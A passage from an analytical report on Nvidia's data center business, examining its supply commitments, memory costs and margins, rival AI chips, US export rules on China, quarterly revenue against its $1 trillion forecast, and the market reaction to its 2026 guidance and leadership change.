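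The true figure could be lower, because some of the new commitments were for other parts. It could also be higher, because the $160 billion is what remains after subtracting the old commitments Nvidia used up by taking delivery of orders during the quarter. Nvidia sold goods that had cost $24.1 billion to produce and added $5.8 billion to its inventory, so it took in roughly $30 billion of supplies. If all of those came from earlier commitments, Nvidia made about $190 billion of new ones, and memory could have accounted for more than $160 billion.

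Ordering memory several years ahead makes sense if prices are rising and new factories take years to build. But Nvidia has not said whether its memory contracts fix the price. If they fix only the quantity, Nvidia has secured its supply, but rising memory prices could still reduce its profit.

### Memory prices and Nvidia's gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of producing what a company sells. Nvidia's was 75.0% in the July quarter, and in May the company had expected about 75% for the whole fiscal year. In August Kress told investors that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and were "headed even higher into next year". She lowered the forecast to 74% for the October quarter and 71% to 72% for the following quarter, and said she expected 72% to 73% for fiscal 2028.

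Nvidia's margin fell later than the company had forecast. It was 74.8% in the October quarter, well above guidance, because Nvidia sold a more profitable mix of products, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*. Nvidia still expected the margin to reach its low point in the January quarter.

A drop of three or four percentage points in gross margin implies a much larger percentage rise in costs. At a 75% margin, $100 of sales costs Nvidia $25 to produce. At 71.5%, the middle of its forecast, the same sales cost $28.50, or 14% more. If memory made up a third of the cost, a 42% rise in memory prices would explain the change. On the $130 billion of revenue that Nvidia forecast for the January quarter, the lower margin would reduce gross profit by about $4.6 billion.

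Nvidia is passing on part of the cost. Kress said price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, and Shilov also linked the new prices to rising costs. If costs stopped rising, the increase of about 15% that Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial described would lift the margin from 71.5% back to about 75%. Nvidia expects only 72% to 73%, which suggests it is preparing for costs to rise by roughly another 11%. A change in product mix could explain some of the difference.

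Kress argued that the shortage was partly good news, since the AI construction boom that raised memory prices was also raising Nvidia's sales. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* likewise called the lower margin the "only blemish" on the August results. Kress is probably right about the cause, but memory makers are taking a larger share of what customers spend on AI. If Nvidia's fiscal 2028 revenue grows as the company expects, each percentage point of margin will be worth about $7.4 billion that year.

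### How far $390 billion could go

Gross margin also helps estimate how much production the commitments could pay for. The table uses Nvidia's November forecast of 75% growth in fiscal 2028 and a 72% margin, the low end of what the company expects for that year.

| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2028 | $741 billion |
| Cost of producing what it sells that year | $208 billion |
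| Supply commitments on October 25, 2026 | $390 billion |
| How long the commitments would last at that rate | 1.9 years |
| Sales they could support if all of the money went into finished products | $1.39 trillion |

The $1.39 trillion in commitments is spread over several years and is not a sales forecast. As of July, more than a third of the money was due after the forecast period ends in 2027, and memory that arrives in 2029, for example, cannot be used in racks built during that period.

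Some of the money also goes toward reserving production capacity. A company may have to pay for the space it reserves on a production line even if it places too few orders to fill it.

Nvidia also needs parts in the right proportions. If memory made up half the cost of a rack, and Nvidia had committed to buy $250 billion of memory and $140 billion of other parts, it could use only $140 billion of the memory until it ordered more of the other parts. The matching parts, worth $280 billion in total, would support $1 trillion of sales. Nvidia does not publish this split, but its large memory purchases in the July quarter make a mismatch plausible.

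The commitments can also understate future sales, because Nvidia will keep ordering parts that suppliers can deliver quickly. On the July schedule, $87 billion was due in fiscal 2028, about 42% of that year's expected production cost. New orders would have to supply much of the remainder, though Nvidia could also use some parts that it bought earlier. The $92 billion due in the second half of fiscal 2027 was about $26 billion more than it needed to produce that half's sales, including its forecast for the final quarter.

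Nvidia has probably ordered enough to meet the $1 trillion forecast, even though some of its supplies are for products outside the forecast, such as gaming cards. After October 25, it had about $535 billion of the forecast left to sell, which would cost about $150 billion to produce at a 72% margin. If half of the $92 billion fell due in the October quarter, the July schedule left $133 billion of orders for the rest of the forecast period. With another $32 billion of inventory, Nvidia had $165 billion of supplies, slightly more than it needed, before it added a net $111 billion in the October quarter.

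### What Nvidia could lose

Because some of Nvidia's promises to suppliers are binding, a sudden fall in demand would leave it paying for parts it could not use.

This happened on a small scale in 2025 with the H20, the Hopper chip for the Chinese market. The US government began requiring a license to export it, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations in the quarter ending in April. Its gross margin that quarter was 60.5%, and would have been about 71% without the charge. Nvidia recovered $180 million of the charge in the next quarter.

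The commitments in October 2026 were about 87 times as large as that charge. If a tenth of them became worthless, Nvidia would lose $39 billion, about half of its $77.5 billion operating income for the October quarter. If half became worthless, it would lose $195 billion, or about two and a half times that quarter's operating income. A fall in demand large enough to cause such a loss would also reduce Nvidia's income.

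A loss of half is unlikely, because Nvidia could use much of the memory and factory capacity for other products. The H20 was harder to save because Nvidia had designed it for one market. Nvidia could also ask suppliers to deliver later, and those that want its future business would have a reason to agree.

Falling memory prices could hurt Nvidia even if it used all the memory it bought. Suppose it agreed to pay $100 billion for memory and the market price then halved. A competitor could buy the same amount for $50 billion and charge less for its machines. Memory prices have often fallen sharply after shortages because the makers all built new factories at about the same time.

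Cisco, which makes network equipment, had a similar problem after the internet boom. It had ordered parts well ahead to keep up with demand, and in 2001 it wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory when customers stopped ordering. Nvidia's exposure may grow further, because it said in November that it might pay some suppliers in advance to help them expand, AlphaSense reported. That money would be harder to recover than a purchase commitment would be to cancel.

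### The first quarter of Vera Rubin

Vera Rubin began shipping on the schedule Nvidia had given in March. In May the company narrowed the start of production shipments to the quarter ending in October, and Kress said on the August call that they had begun that month. These dates do not show whether Nvidia had hoped to ship earlier.

Nvidia planned for Vera Rubin to bring in $20 billion in its first quarter, or about 20% of data center revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Vera Rubin sales came to nearly $20 billion, which was between 18% and 19% of data center revenue. Total data center revenue was higher than Nvidia had forecast because it sold more of its other products.

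Nvidia called the Vera Rubin launch the fastest in its history. In dollars it was much larger than Blackwell's, which brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025. But Vera Rubin replaced the older generation more slowly than Blackwell, which made up about 31% of data center revenue that quarter.

Experience with the NVL72 rack probably helped. Huang said in August that the first version had been very hard to build because Nvidia had to reinvent its supply chain, systems and software. Vera Rubin is the third version, after Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra. The Blackwell chip itself also needed a late change in 2024, when Nvidia altered the template TSMC uses to print it because too many chips were faulty.

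By the March conference, Nvidia had shelved one member of the Vera Rubin family, the Rubin CPX processor for long inputs, while planning to ship the Groq-based chips in 2026, according to the title of a Tom's Hardware interview with Nvidia vice president Ian Buck. The $1 trillion forecast apparently excluded both products, so shelving Rubin CPX did not affect it.

At about $8.2 million of Nvidia revenue per rack, $20 billion would buy about 2,400 racks. If Blackwell makes up a third of the remaining sales in the forecast, Nvidia will need to sell another $356 billion of Vera Rubin by the end of 2027, or about $75 billion a quarter, nearly four times the first quarter's sales. If suppliers cannot support that rate, Nvidia can make up some of the shortfall with Blackwell, though Blackwell also needs memory and packaging.

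### Evidence that supply limits sales

Nvidia said in August that supply limited its expected growth for fiscal 2028 to about 70%. Morningstar reasoned that month that the forecast would prove too low if suppliers expanded faster than expected. In November, Nvidia raised the forecast to 75%, citing both stronger demand and additional supply, according to AlphaSense.

Suppliers were describing shortages before Nvidia gave that forecast. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. In December, Micron said it could meet only half to two thirds of some important customers' demand. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's chips were their main bottleneck. Suppliers have some reason to stress scarcity because they benefit from high prices, but they are unlikely to turn away paying customers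 by choice.

The memory shortage also spread beyond AI. Nvidia reported that expensive memory had slowed sales of consumer PCs in the April and July quarters. It had little reason to exaggerate this, since it sells graphics chips for those PCs.

Rising GPU rents are further evidence. In May Nvidia said that rents for the H100, a Hopper GPU, had risen 20% since January, and that cloud prices for the older A100 had risen 15%. By November some customers were renewing contracts for Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price, and rents for the B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU, had risen more than 60% since its introduction. All these figures come from Nvidia, which could have picked the most favorable contracts. Still, many companies rent out GPUs and could contradict it if rents were falling.

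Higher rents show that machines are scarce, but not that the customers renting them earn more. Nvidia said in November that the price of tokens had fallen nearly 60% since May. In the six months before May, it had increased the token output of a Blackwell Ultra rack 2.7-fold. If output rose by the same factor again while token prices fell 60%, a fully used rack would earn only about 8% more. Customers who pay much higher rents for such a small gain must accept lower profits, sell more expensive services, or rely on investors.

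Nvidia's inventory gives little sign of weak demand. At July's rate of production, it would have lasted about 119 days, up from 115 in April, and Nvidia was stocking up for the launch of Vera Rubin. Weak demand would probably have raised the figure much more by leaving systems unsold. However, the figure excludes systems that customers had bought but could not yet use.

Some of the demand Nvidia counts could not become sales immediately even if it had more chips, because a customer may want racks before it has a building with power for them. Management said in November that it decides which customers to supply partly by whether they have a data center ready and the money to pay. Nvidia's own investments and guarantees also help some customers afford what they say they want.

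Customers may also exaggerate their needs. Nvidia could fill 85% of demand, based on its August figures. A cloud company that needs 100 racks and expects to get only that share of its order has a reason to ask for 118. If all customers had padded their forecasts by 18%, Nvidia could meet their actual needs in full. Nvidia has close contact with its largest customers and probably discounts some of their forecasts, but it has not explained how.

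Padding of that size would not by itself threaten the $1 trillion, because customers would still want everything Nvidia could produce. Once supply caught up, however, customers would no longer need to ask for more than they wanted, and Nvidia's orders could shrink while it still had to buy tens of billions of dollars of parts for 2028 and 2029.

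## Rival chips and the Chinese market

Nvidia's largest customers can also buy AI chips from AMD, rent them from Google and Amazon, or design their own. Between October 2025 and April 2026 they announced plans for nearly 35 gigawatts of these chips, about as much capacity as the $1 trillion forecast implies for Nvidia. Much of it is due after 2027, however, and rivals will probably take few of the forecast sales while AI chips are scarce. Direct sales to China matter even less to the forecast, because the AI chips Nvidia could sell there were Hoppers, which the total excludes. The total includes systems that data centers elsewhere rent to Chinese companies, and in November 2026 the US government restricted those.

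### The alternatives

Google has used its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), for more than a decade. A TPU passes numbers directly from one multiplier to the next in a large grid, so it fetches data from memory less often. It is less flexible than a GPU, but it suits AI models because most of their work is multiplication. Google designs TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, runs its Gemini models on them and rents them to cloud customers.

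Amazon rents out its Trainium chips through AWS. Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA chips mainly serve those companies' own products. AMD is the closest substitute for Nvidia because it sells GPUs to anyone. It planned to ship its first 72-GPU rack, Helios, in the second half of 2026. Each GPU in the rack would have 432 gigabytes of memory, compared with 288 for Nvidia's Rubin.

The table lists large commitments that the companies announced from October 2025 to April 2026.

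| Chips | User | Announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs | Anthropic | October 2025 | Up to 1 million chips, over 1 gigawatt in 2026 |
| Google TPUs | Anthropic | April 2026 | About 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 |
| Amazon Trainium | OpenAI | February 2026 | 2 gigawatts |
| Amazon Trainium | Anthropic | April 2026 | Up to 5 gigawatts |
| AMD GPUs | OpenAI | October 2025 | Up to 6 gigawatts, starting in late 2026 |
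| AMD GPUs | Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 gigawatts |
| OpenAI's own chip, designed with Broadcom | OpenAI | October 2025 | 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 |
| Meta's own chips | Meta | April 2026 | Over 1 gigawatt |

These are plans, like many of Nvidia's own large agreements, and several run to the end of the decade.

To win OpenAI and Meta as customers, AMD in effect gave them a large discount at its shareholders' expense. As OpenAI buys more of AMD's GPUs, it earns the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, and Meta has a similar deal. OpenAI can get the last of its shares only if AMD's share price reaches $600. At that price, the full 160 million would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt of GPUs OpenAI buys.

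### What the same output costs

When Amazon launched Trainium2 in December 2024, it said the chip gave customers 30% to 40% better price performance than the Nvidia-based machines it then rented out. A job that cost $100 on those machines would therefore cost about $71 to $77 on Trainium2. Amazon can charge less partly because it does not pay Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% on its own chips.

This is a seller's claim, and the Nvidia machines in the comparison were Hoppers. Kress said on Nvidia's May 2026 call that new software had cut the cost per token on Blackwell Ultra by 60% in six months. That is also a seller's claim, but if it is even roughly right, a rival with a 30% advantage could lose it within a year unless its own chips improved as fast.

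The cost of the rest of the data center also favors the more efficient chip. By Huang's August figures, a gigawatt of data center costs $60 billion, with $40 billion going to Nvidia for Vera Rubin and $20 billion to everything else. If a rival's chips produce half as much per watt, the customer needs two gigawatts for the same output and pays the $20 billion twice. The table shows the most a customer could pay for the rival's chips without spending more overall, excluding running costs.

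| Rival's output per watt, compared with Vera Rubin | Gigawatts needed | Cost of everything else | Break-even price of the rival's chips, per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| 80% | 1.25 | $25 billion | $28 billion |
| 50% | 2 | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| 33% | 3 | $60 billion | Nothing |

Huang's remark that the wrong chips would be too expensive even if free is therefore true of chips with less than a third of Vera Rubin's output per watt. Google's TPUs probably produce much more than that. By December 2025 Broadcom had $21 billion of orders for TPU racks for Anthropic. If those orders cover the gigawatt planned for 2026, the TPUs would be cheaper than Vera Rubin for the same output as long as they produced at least 68% as much per watt. To be cheaper than Blackwell, which costs $25 billion per gigawatt, they would need to produce about 91% as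 much per watt as Blackwell does.

### What keeps customers with Nvidia

Programmers have been writing software for CUDA since 2006, and moving it to another chip takes skilled engineers. Whether the move pays off depends on how much the customer spends on computing. Suppose moving costs $100 million and cuts computing costs by 20%. A lab that spends $10 billion a year would save $2 billion a year, but a company that spends $100 million a year would need five years to break even. Anthropic already runs its models on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, so software is a weak barrier to switching for the very largest buyers.

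The argument is stronger for AI clouds, which need machines that any tenant can use. Huang called Nvidia's systems "the most rentable of any computing platform in the world" and said they run every frontier model. A cloud that loses a tenant can rent the same racks to another, so lenders more readily accept them as collateral. Rising rents for old Hopper GPUs support this argument, although the shortage has probably raised rents for other chips too.

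Every large cloud also offers Nvidia's systems, whereas a customer that wants Trainium has to use AWS. These advantages protect ACIE sales better than sales to hyperscalers, because AI clouds want complete systems and hyperscalers have the engineers to do without them.

### Market share

Estimates of Nvidia's market share range from about 60% to more than 80%, depending on what they measure. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia accounted for just over 60% of the computing power of all AI chips sold. It worked out each maker's sales from financial reports, company statements and analysts' estimates, then converted the chips into an equivalent number of H100s.

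Nvidia's share of revenue is higher, which is consistent with Jay Goldberg's figure of more than 80%. The table compares sales in spring 2025 and spring 2026. The companies' quarters end as much as a month apart, and Broadcom's 2026 figure is its own forecast.

| | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, data center | $39.1 billion | $75.2 billion | 92% |
| Broadcom, AI chips | $4.4 billion | $10.7 billion | 143% |
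| AMD, data center | $3.7 billion | $5.8 billion | 57% |
| Nvidia's share of the three | 83% | 82% | |

AMD's figure includes ordinary server processors, which makes Nvidia's share look too low, and leaving out Trainium makes it look too high. The gap between 60% and 82% probably comes mostly from price, because Google pays Broadcom much less for a TPU than it would pay Nvidia for the same computing power. A customer that switches to TPUs therefore takes more revenue from Nvidia than it gives to Broadcom.

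### Is Nvidia gaining share in inference?

In May 2026 Huang said Nvidia was "gaining share tremendously fast in inference". He attributed this to more companies building frontier models on Nvidia's systems, and to Anthropic, where Nvidia's coverage had been "largely zero until just recently", now adding a great deal of Nvidia capacity. He gave no figure for the gain, and chipmakers do not report inference sales separately.

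Total sales do not show Nvidia gaining share quickly. By the figures above, its share slipped by about a percentage point in the year before he spoke. The drop was due to China, because sales in the spring of 2025 included $4.6 billion of H20 chips, mostly for Chinese customers. Without those chips, Nvidia's share rose from 81% to 82%. Amazon said in April that its chip business, which includes ordinary processors, was bringing in more than $20 billion a year and more than doubling annually.

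Huang also said Nvidia was gaining share at the hyperscalers. Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, told him on the same call that many forecasts put growth in hyperscalers' capital spending at 90% to 100% in 2026. Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue grew 86% in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, which suggests that its share of that spending was flat or slightly lower.

He was probably right about Anthropic, but the effect on Nvidia's overall share is less clear. Anthropic's commitments in the first table total about 9.5 gigawatts of rival chips, compared with the one gigawatt of Nvidia systems that Nvidia has disclosed. The Nvidia figure is probably higher, since Anthropic also rents from several clouds. If Anthropic grows faster than other labs and gets most of its computing from Google and Amazon, Nvidia could lose share in the whole market even while gaining share at Anthropic. OpenAI,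 meanwhile, has turned to alternatives to Nvidia, adding AMD chips, Trainium and its own chip.

Nvidia's position had improved by the autumn. The company reported that data center revenue grew 110% in the year to the October 2026 quarter, so a rival had to more than double its sales to match that growth.

### When rivals' growth would cost Nvidia sales

In 2026, customers across the market generally wanted more racks than Nvidia could supply, so AMD could sell more without reducing Nvidia's sales. For example, a customer that wanted 118 racks and could get only 100 from Nvidia might buy the other 18 from AMD.

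The unmet demand gives Nvidia some protection from rivals. If demand for its products in fiscal 2028 is still about $847 billion, customers could move another $106 billion of orders to rivals before Nvidia's sales fell below the $741 billion it forecast in November. Broadcom said in March that it expected more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue in 2027. Customers had probably accounted for much of that spending when they told Nvidia how much they wanted to buy, so not all of it would reduce the $106 billion.

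Rivals can still take sales from Nvidia during a shortage in two ways. They use the same packaging and memory suppliers, so their orders can limit Nvidia's production, although Nvidia's large supply commitments reduce that risk. Their chips can also use up the power available at a site. If a hyperscaler fills a one-gigawatt site with its own chips, Nvidia loses that site for years, even if the hyperscaler wanted more GPUs. A power shortage therefore protects Nvidia less than a chip shortage does.

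Once supply catches up, customers can choose on price. Nvidia's margins would probably suffer first, because it could cut prices a long way and still make a profit. Management said in November that it was confident in its pricing but might adjust it as competition changed, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). The main frontier labs are the customers best placed to switch, and Kress expected them to provide about 15% of data center revenue this year, or about $59 billion if the January quarter matches guidance.

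Nvidia expected to be short of supplies until at least the end of fiscal 2028, about a month after the forecast period ends. If so, competition mainly threatens its sales from 2028 onward.

### What Nvidia could sell in China

The US and Chinese governments both decide what Nvidia can sell in China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of advanced chips, and Chinese officials can discourage companies from buying the chips or stop shipments at customs.

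In early 2025 Nvidia needed no license to sell the H20 in China, a chip it had slowed down to comply with US rules. The US government began requiring one in April. It agreed to grant licenses that summer in return for 15% of the revenue, but by then Chinese officials were questioning the chip's security and urging companies to avoid it. Kress blamed the missing orders on "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Huawei and other Chinese companies make rival chips. Fortune (2025) reported that US and Chinese restrictions also blocked sales of Nvidia's flagship GPUs in China at the time.

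In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much faster Hopper chip, with the US government taking 25%. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for certain chips. The rule requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and applicants must list any remote users in China and several other countries.

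| Quarter ended | What US rules allowed | AI chips sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20, without a license until April 9 | About $4.6 billion |
| July 2025 | H20, with a license | No H20 sales |
| October 2025 | H20, with a license | About $50 million |
| April 2026 | H200, with a license | No H200 sales |
| July 2026 | Hopper chips, with a license | Under $0.9 billion |

In May 2026 Kress said Nvidia did not know whether China would allow imports of the H200. The small sales in the July quarter show that some Hopper chips reached China. Nvidia's guidance of $130 billion for the January 2027 quarter still assumes no data center computing revenue from China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

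None of these sales counts toward the $1 trillion, and large H200 orders could reduce the total slightly by using memory and factory capacity that Nvidia needs for Blackwell. China would add to the total only if Nvidia were allowed to sell a Blackwell or Rubin chip there. Huang said in 2025 that the Chinese AI market could soon be worth about $50 billion a year. If Nvidia won half of that market for one year with a Blackwell chip, the total would rise by $25 billion, or 2.5%.

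### Chips outside China for Chinese companies

Chinese companies also use Nvidia's newest chips in other countries. If a Malaysian company buys Blackwell racks and rents them to a Chinese AI lab, the sale counts toward the $1 trillion.

US rules have required exporters since November 2023 to get a license to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are for a data center elsewhere, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance on May 31 that this requirement still applied. A Chinese company could avoid it by renting chips from a foreign data center.

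The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. A Blackwell GPU in an NVL72 scores about 40,000, so roughly 300 GPUs, or four racks, would reach it. A data center cannot avoid the rule by splitting work between linked sites.

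The rule also covers later changes of use, so an owner who buys racks for another customer cannot later fill the empty ones with Chinese tenants. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

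Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Sales to companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports them. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, but the local company YTL, one of Nvidia's sovereign customers, could not.

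| US measure | Likely effect on the $1 trillion |
|---|---|
| January 2026 rule on chip exports to China | None directly, because it led to sales of Hopper chips |
| May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' data centers abroad | Very small reduction, since the requirement already existed |
| November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies | Reduction, unless Nvidia sells the systems elsewhere |
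| November 2026 licenses for five more countries | Delays, and some lost sales to local companies |
| Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 | Little beyond the November rule, which already covers much of the same ground |

Nvidia has not said how many of its systems serve Chinese companies abroad, but one case gives an idea of the scale. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. Those deals equal about 1.2% of the forecast. Assuming Chinese companies would have used 5% of the $535 billion of systems left to sell, the rules would put about $27 billion at risk. As long as demand exceeds supply by several times that amount, Nvidia should be able to sell most of those systems to other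 customers.

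## Sales so far against the forecast

Nvidia took in about $465 billion of data center revenue from late January 2025 to October 25, 2026. To reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, it had to average about $113 billion a quarter from then on, 5% more than in its latest quarter. Nvidia's November guidance implies roughly $1.1 trillion of Blackwell and Vera Rubin sales over the three years. If sales held steady at the rate Nvidia expects for the January 2027 quarter, data center revenue would still reach about $1 trillion, but some of it would come from products the forecast leaves out.

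### Seven quarters of revenue

The figures through January 2026 follow from Nvidia's results for fiscal 2026. The April 2026 figure comes from NVIDIA (2026), which also gives the growth rate used to calculate the April 2025 figure.

| Quarter ended | Data center revenue | Change from previous quarter | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 27, 2025 | $39.1 billion | +10% | $39.1 billion |
| July 27, 2025 | $41.1 billion | +5% | $80.2 billion |
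| October 26, 2025 | $51.2 billion | +25% | $131.4 billion |
| January 25, 2026 | $62.3 billion | +22% | $193.7 billion |
| April 26, 2026 | $75.2 billion | +21% | $268.9 billion |
| July 26, 2026 | $89.0 billion | +18% | $357.9 billion |
| October 25, 2026 | $107.6 billion | +21% | $465.5 billion |

Revenue has grown by about a fifth in each of the last five quarters. If it had grown at the pace of early 2025 instead, sales through 2027 would fall far short of the forecast $1 trillion.

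Nvidia had sold about $234 billion by the day of the March keynote, and it sold about $231 billion more by October 25. The later sales were 30% of what it still needed to reach $1 trillion, and they took 34% of the time between the keynote and the end of 2027. A company with rising sales will be behind an even pace at this stage, so the gap alone is no cause for concern.

### What the revenue includes besides Blackwell and Rubin

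Nvidia does not publish sales by chip generation, but its executives have disclosed some sales that do not count toward the $1 trillion. The most recent disclosure is $2.4 billion of Hopper products sold to China under US licenses in the October 2026 quarter, according to AlphaSense. Nvidia said in November that it was no longer shipping these products.

| Adjustment to the $465.5 billion | Amount | Basis |
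|---|---|---|
| H20 chips, April 2025 quarter | −$4.6 billion | Disclosed |
| All Hopper chips, October 2025 quarter | −$2 billion | Disclosed |
| Hopper chips for China, July 2026 quarter | −$0.9 billion | Disclosed as a maximum |
| Hopper chips for China, October 2026 quarter | −$2.4 billion | Disclosed |
| Vera processors sold on their own | −$10 billion | Assumes half of the nearly $20 billion expected for the year |
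| Blackwell sales from January 1 to 26, 2025 | +$3 billion | Blackwell's $11 billion that quarter, spread evenly |
| Sales that count toward the $1 trillion | About $449 billion | |

Other sales probably belong in the table too. Nvidia was still selling ordinary Hopper chips in the first half of 2025, and it has not said how many. If they made up a fifth of data center revenue in those two quarters, in addition to H20 sales, another $16 billion would have to be subtracted. The Groq-based racks had only just gone into production, so they can't have brought in much by October.

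### What remains to be sold

The period from October 26, 2026 to the end of 2027 is 432 days, or about 4.7 quarters of 13 weeks. To reach the forecast, Nvidia would have to sell another $535 billion in that time by the simple count of data center revenue, which is $113 billion a quarter, or $551 billion by the stricter count, which is $116 billion a quarter.

In March, Nvidia needed to average about $106 billion in sales a quarter to meet the forecast, 70% more than it had ever sold in a quarter. The required average has since gone up because sales in the following quarters were below it, but by November it was only 5% to 8% more than Nvidia's best quarter so far.

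Nvidia expects to reach roughly this level immediately. It forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending on January 31, 2027. If its other businesses again bring in $8.2 billion, about $122 billion will come from data centers. That quarter has 14 weeks, so the 13-week equivalent is about $113 billion.

### The August guidance

On August 26, 2026, Nvidia gave its first guidance for a full year ahead. Kress said revenue would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, which roughly matches calendar 2027. Analysts had expected growth of 44%, to about $570 billion, while Gerut calculated that the guidance implied revenue of $690 billion to $700 billion. Hsiao (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%* that Nvidia had based the 70% figure on the supply it could secure, not on demand.

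This guidance overtook the March figure without formally replacing it. It covers everything Nvidia sells in one fiscal year, and investors can compare it directly with the accounts. Huang said he made the change because he wanted everyone to have the same information.

Nvidia's shares dipped in after-hours trading, then rose more than 4% once Kress gave the forecast, according to Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026). The rise added about $200 billion to the value of the company, which was worth a little over $5 trillion.

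That is a fairly small reaction. The guidance was about $125 billion above what analysts had expected for the year. In the July quarter, Nvidia kept about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, excluding gains on its shareholdings. At that rate, the additional revenue would add about $70 billion in profit. Investors paid about three times that amount, compared with nearly 20 times expected annual profit in March. They seem to have treated much of the increase as temporary, though some may already have expected more than the published consensus.

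### The November guidance

On November 17 Nvidia raised its growth forecast from 70% to about 75%. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that investors had wondered whether Nvidia would withdraw the forecast after Huang's resignation five days earlier.

More than half of the dollar increase in the fiscal 2028 figure came from a higher starting point. In August, Nvidia's forecast implied fiscal 2027 revenue of about $409 billion, and by November that had risen to about $424 billion. At 70% growth, the higher base would have added about $25 billion to the fiscal 2028 figure. The other five percentage points of growth added about $21 billion.

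Quarterly revenue was also above the analyst consensus, at $115.8 billion against $109.1 billion. Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, above the consensus of $125.1 billion. It has beaten its own guidance in every quarter since the keynote.

| Quarter ended | Guidance | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 26, 2026 | $78.0 billion | $81.6 billion | +5% |
| July 26, 2026 | $91.0 billion | $96.2 billion | +6% |
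| October 25, 2026 | $108.0 billion | $115.8 billion | +7% |

Nvidia has beaten its guidance by a growing margin partly because of China. It assumed no data center computing revenue from China in its guidance for the October quarter (NVIDIA, 2026), but then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there. Excluding the Chinese sales, Nvidia beat its guidance by about 5% each time. If it beats its guidance by 5% again, revenue for the January quarter will be about $136 billion.

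The good results did not help the shares for long.

| Date in 2026 | News | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|
| August 26 | Guidance of 70% growth | Up more than 4% after hours |
| November 9 to 17 | Huang's resignation and a wider fall in AI shares | Down 17% |
| November 17, evening | Results and guidance of 75% growth | Up 4% to 5% after hours |
| November 18 | First full day of trading after the results | Down 2.9% |
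| November 19 | | Down 3.3% |
| November 23 | Huang's return | Up about 34% around midday |

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) reported the 17% fall, and Choe's *S&P 500 losing streak hits five days* (2026) reported the next day's loss. Other news was also weighing on the market. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) reported that the minutes of the Federal Reserve's October meeting had strengthened expectations of a rise in interest rates. Higher rates tend to lower the share prices of companies whose profits are expected far in the future. Semblen's *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings* reported that Nvidia's decline on November 19 was its sixth in a row. The US rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies also took effect that day.

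It is hard to tell how investors judged the new guidance because so much else happened in the same two weeks. They clearly reacted less strongly to it than to the change of chief executive.

### Huang's resignation and return

Kress raised the guidance as interim chief executive, a role she had held since Huang resigned on November 12. *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO* (Condon and Chan, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said on the same earnings call that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. But on November 23, Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to bring him back. Kress is again only chief financial officer, and a committee of independent directors is continuing its investigation.

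Most analysts thought the forecast would still hold after Huang's departure. Vivek Arya of Bank of America called Huang "irreplaceable" but said he had built the foundation of a very strong company, EconoTimes reported. Most of the sales due in 2027 already depended on orders, supply agreements and products that Huang had put in place, so a new chief executive could have had more effect on sales in 2028 and later.

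The main risk was to Nvidia's deals with other AI companies. Some investors feared that without Huang, Nvidia's investments in those companies and its support for the wider industry would weaken, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. On November 18, the rating agency Moody's lowered the outlook for Nvidia's credit rating from positive to stable. It said that Nvidia's growth strategy relied on a huge network of AI relationships and that the company had no formal succession plan, according to Cailian Press's *什么信号？穆迪下调英伟达评级展望* (2026). Moody's left the rating itself at Aa1, its second highest, and still called Nvidia's finances extremely strong.

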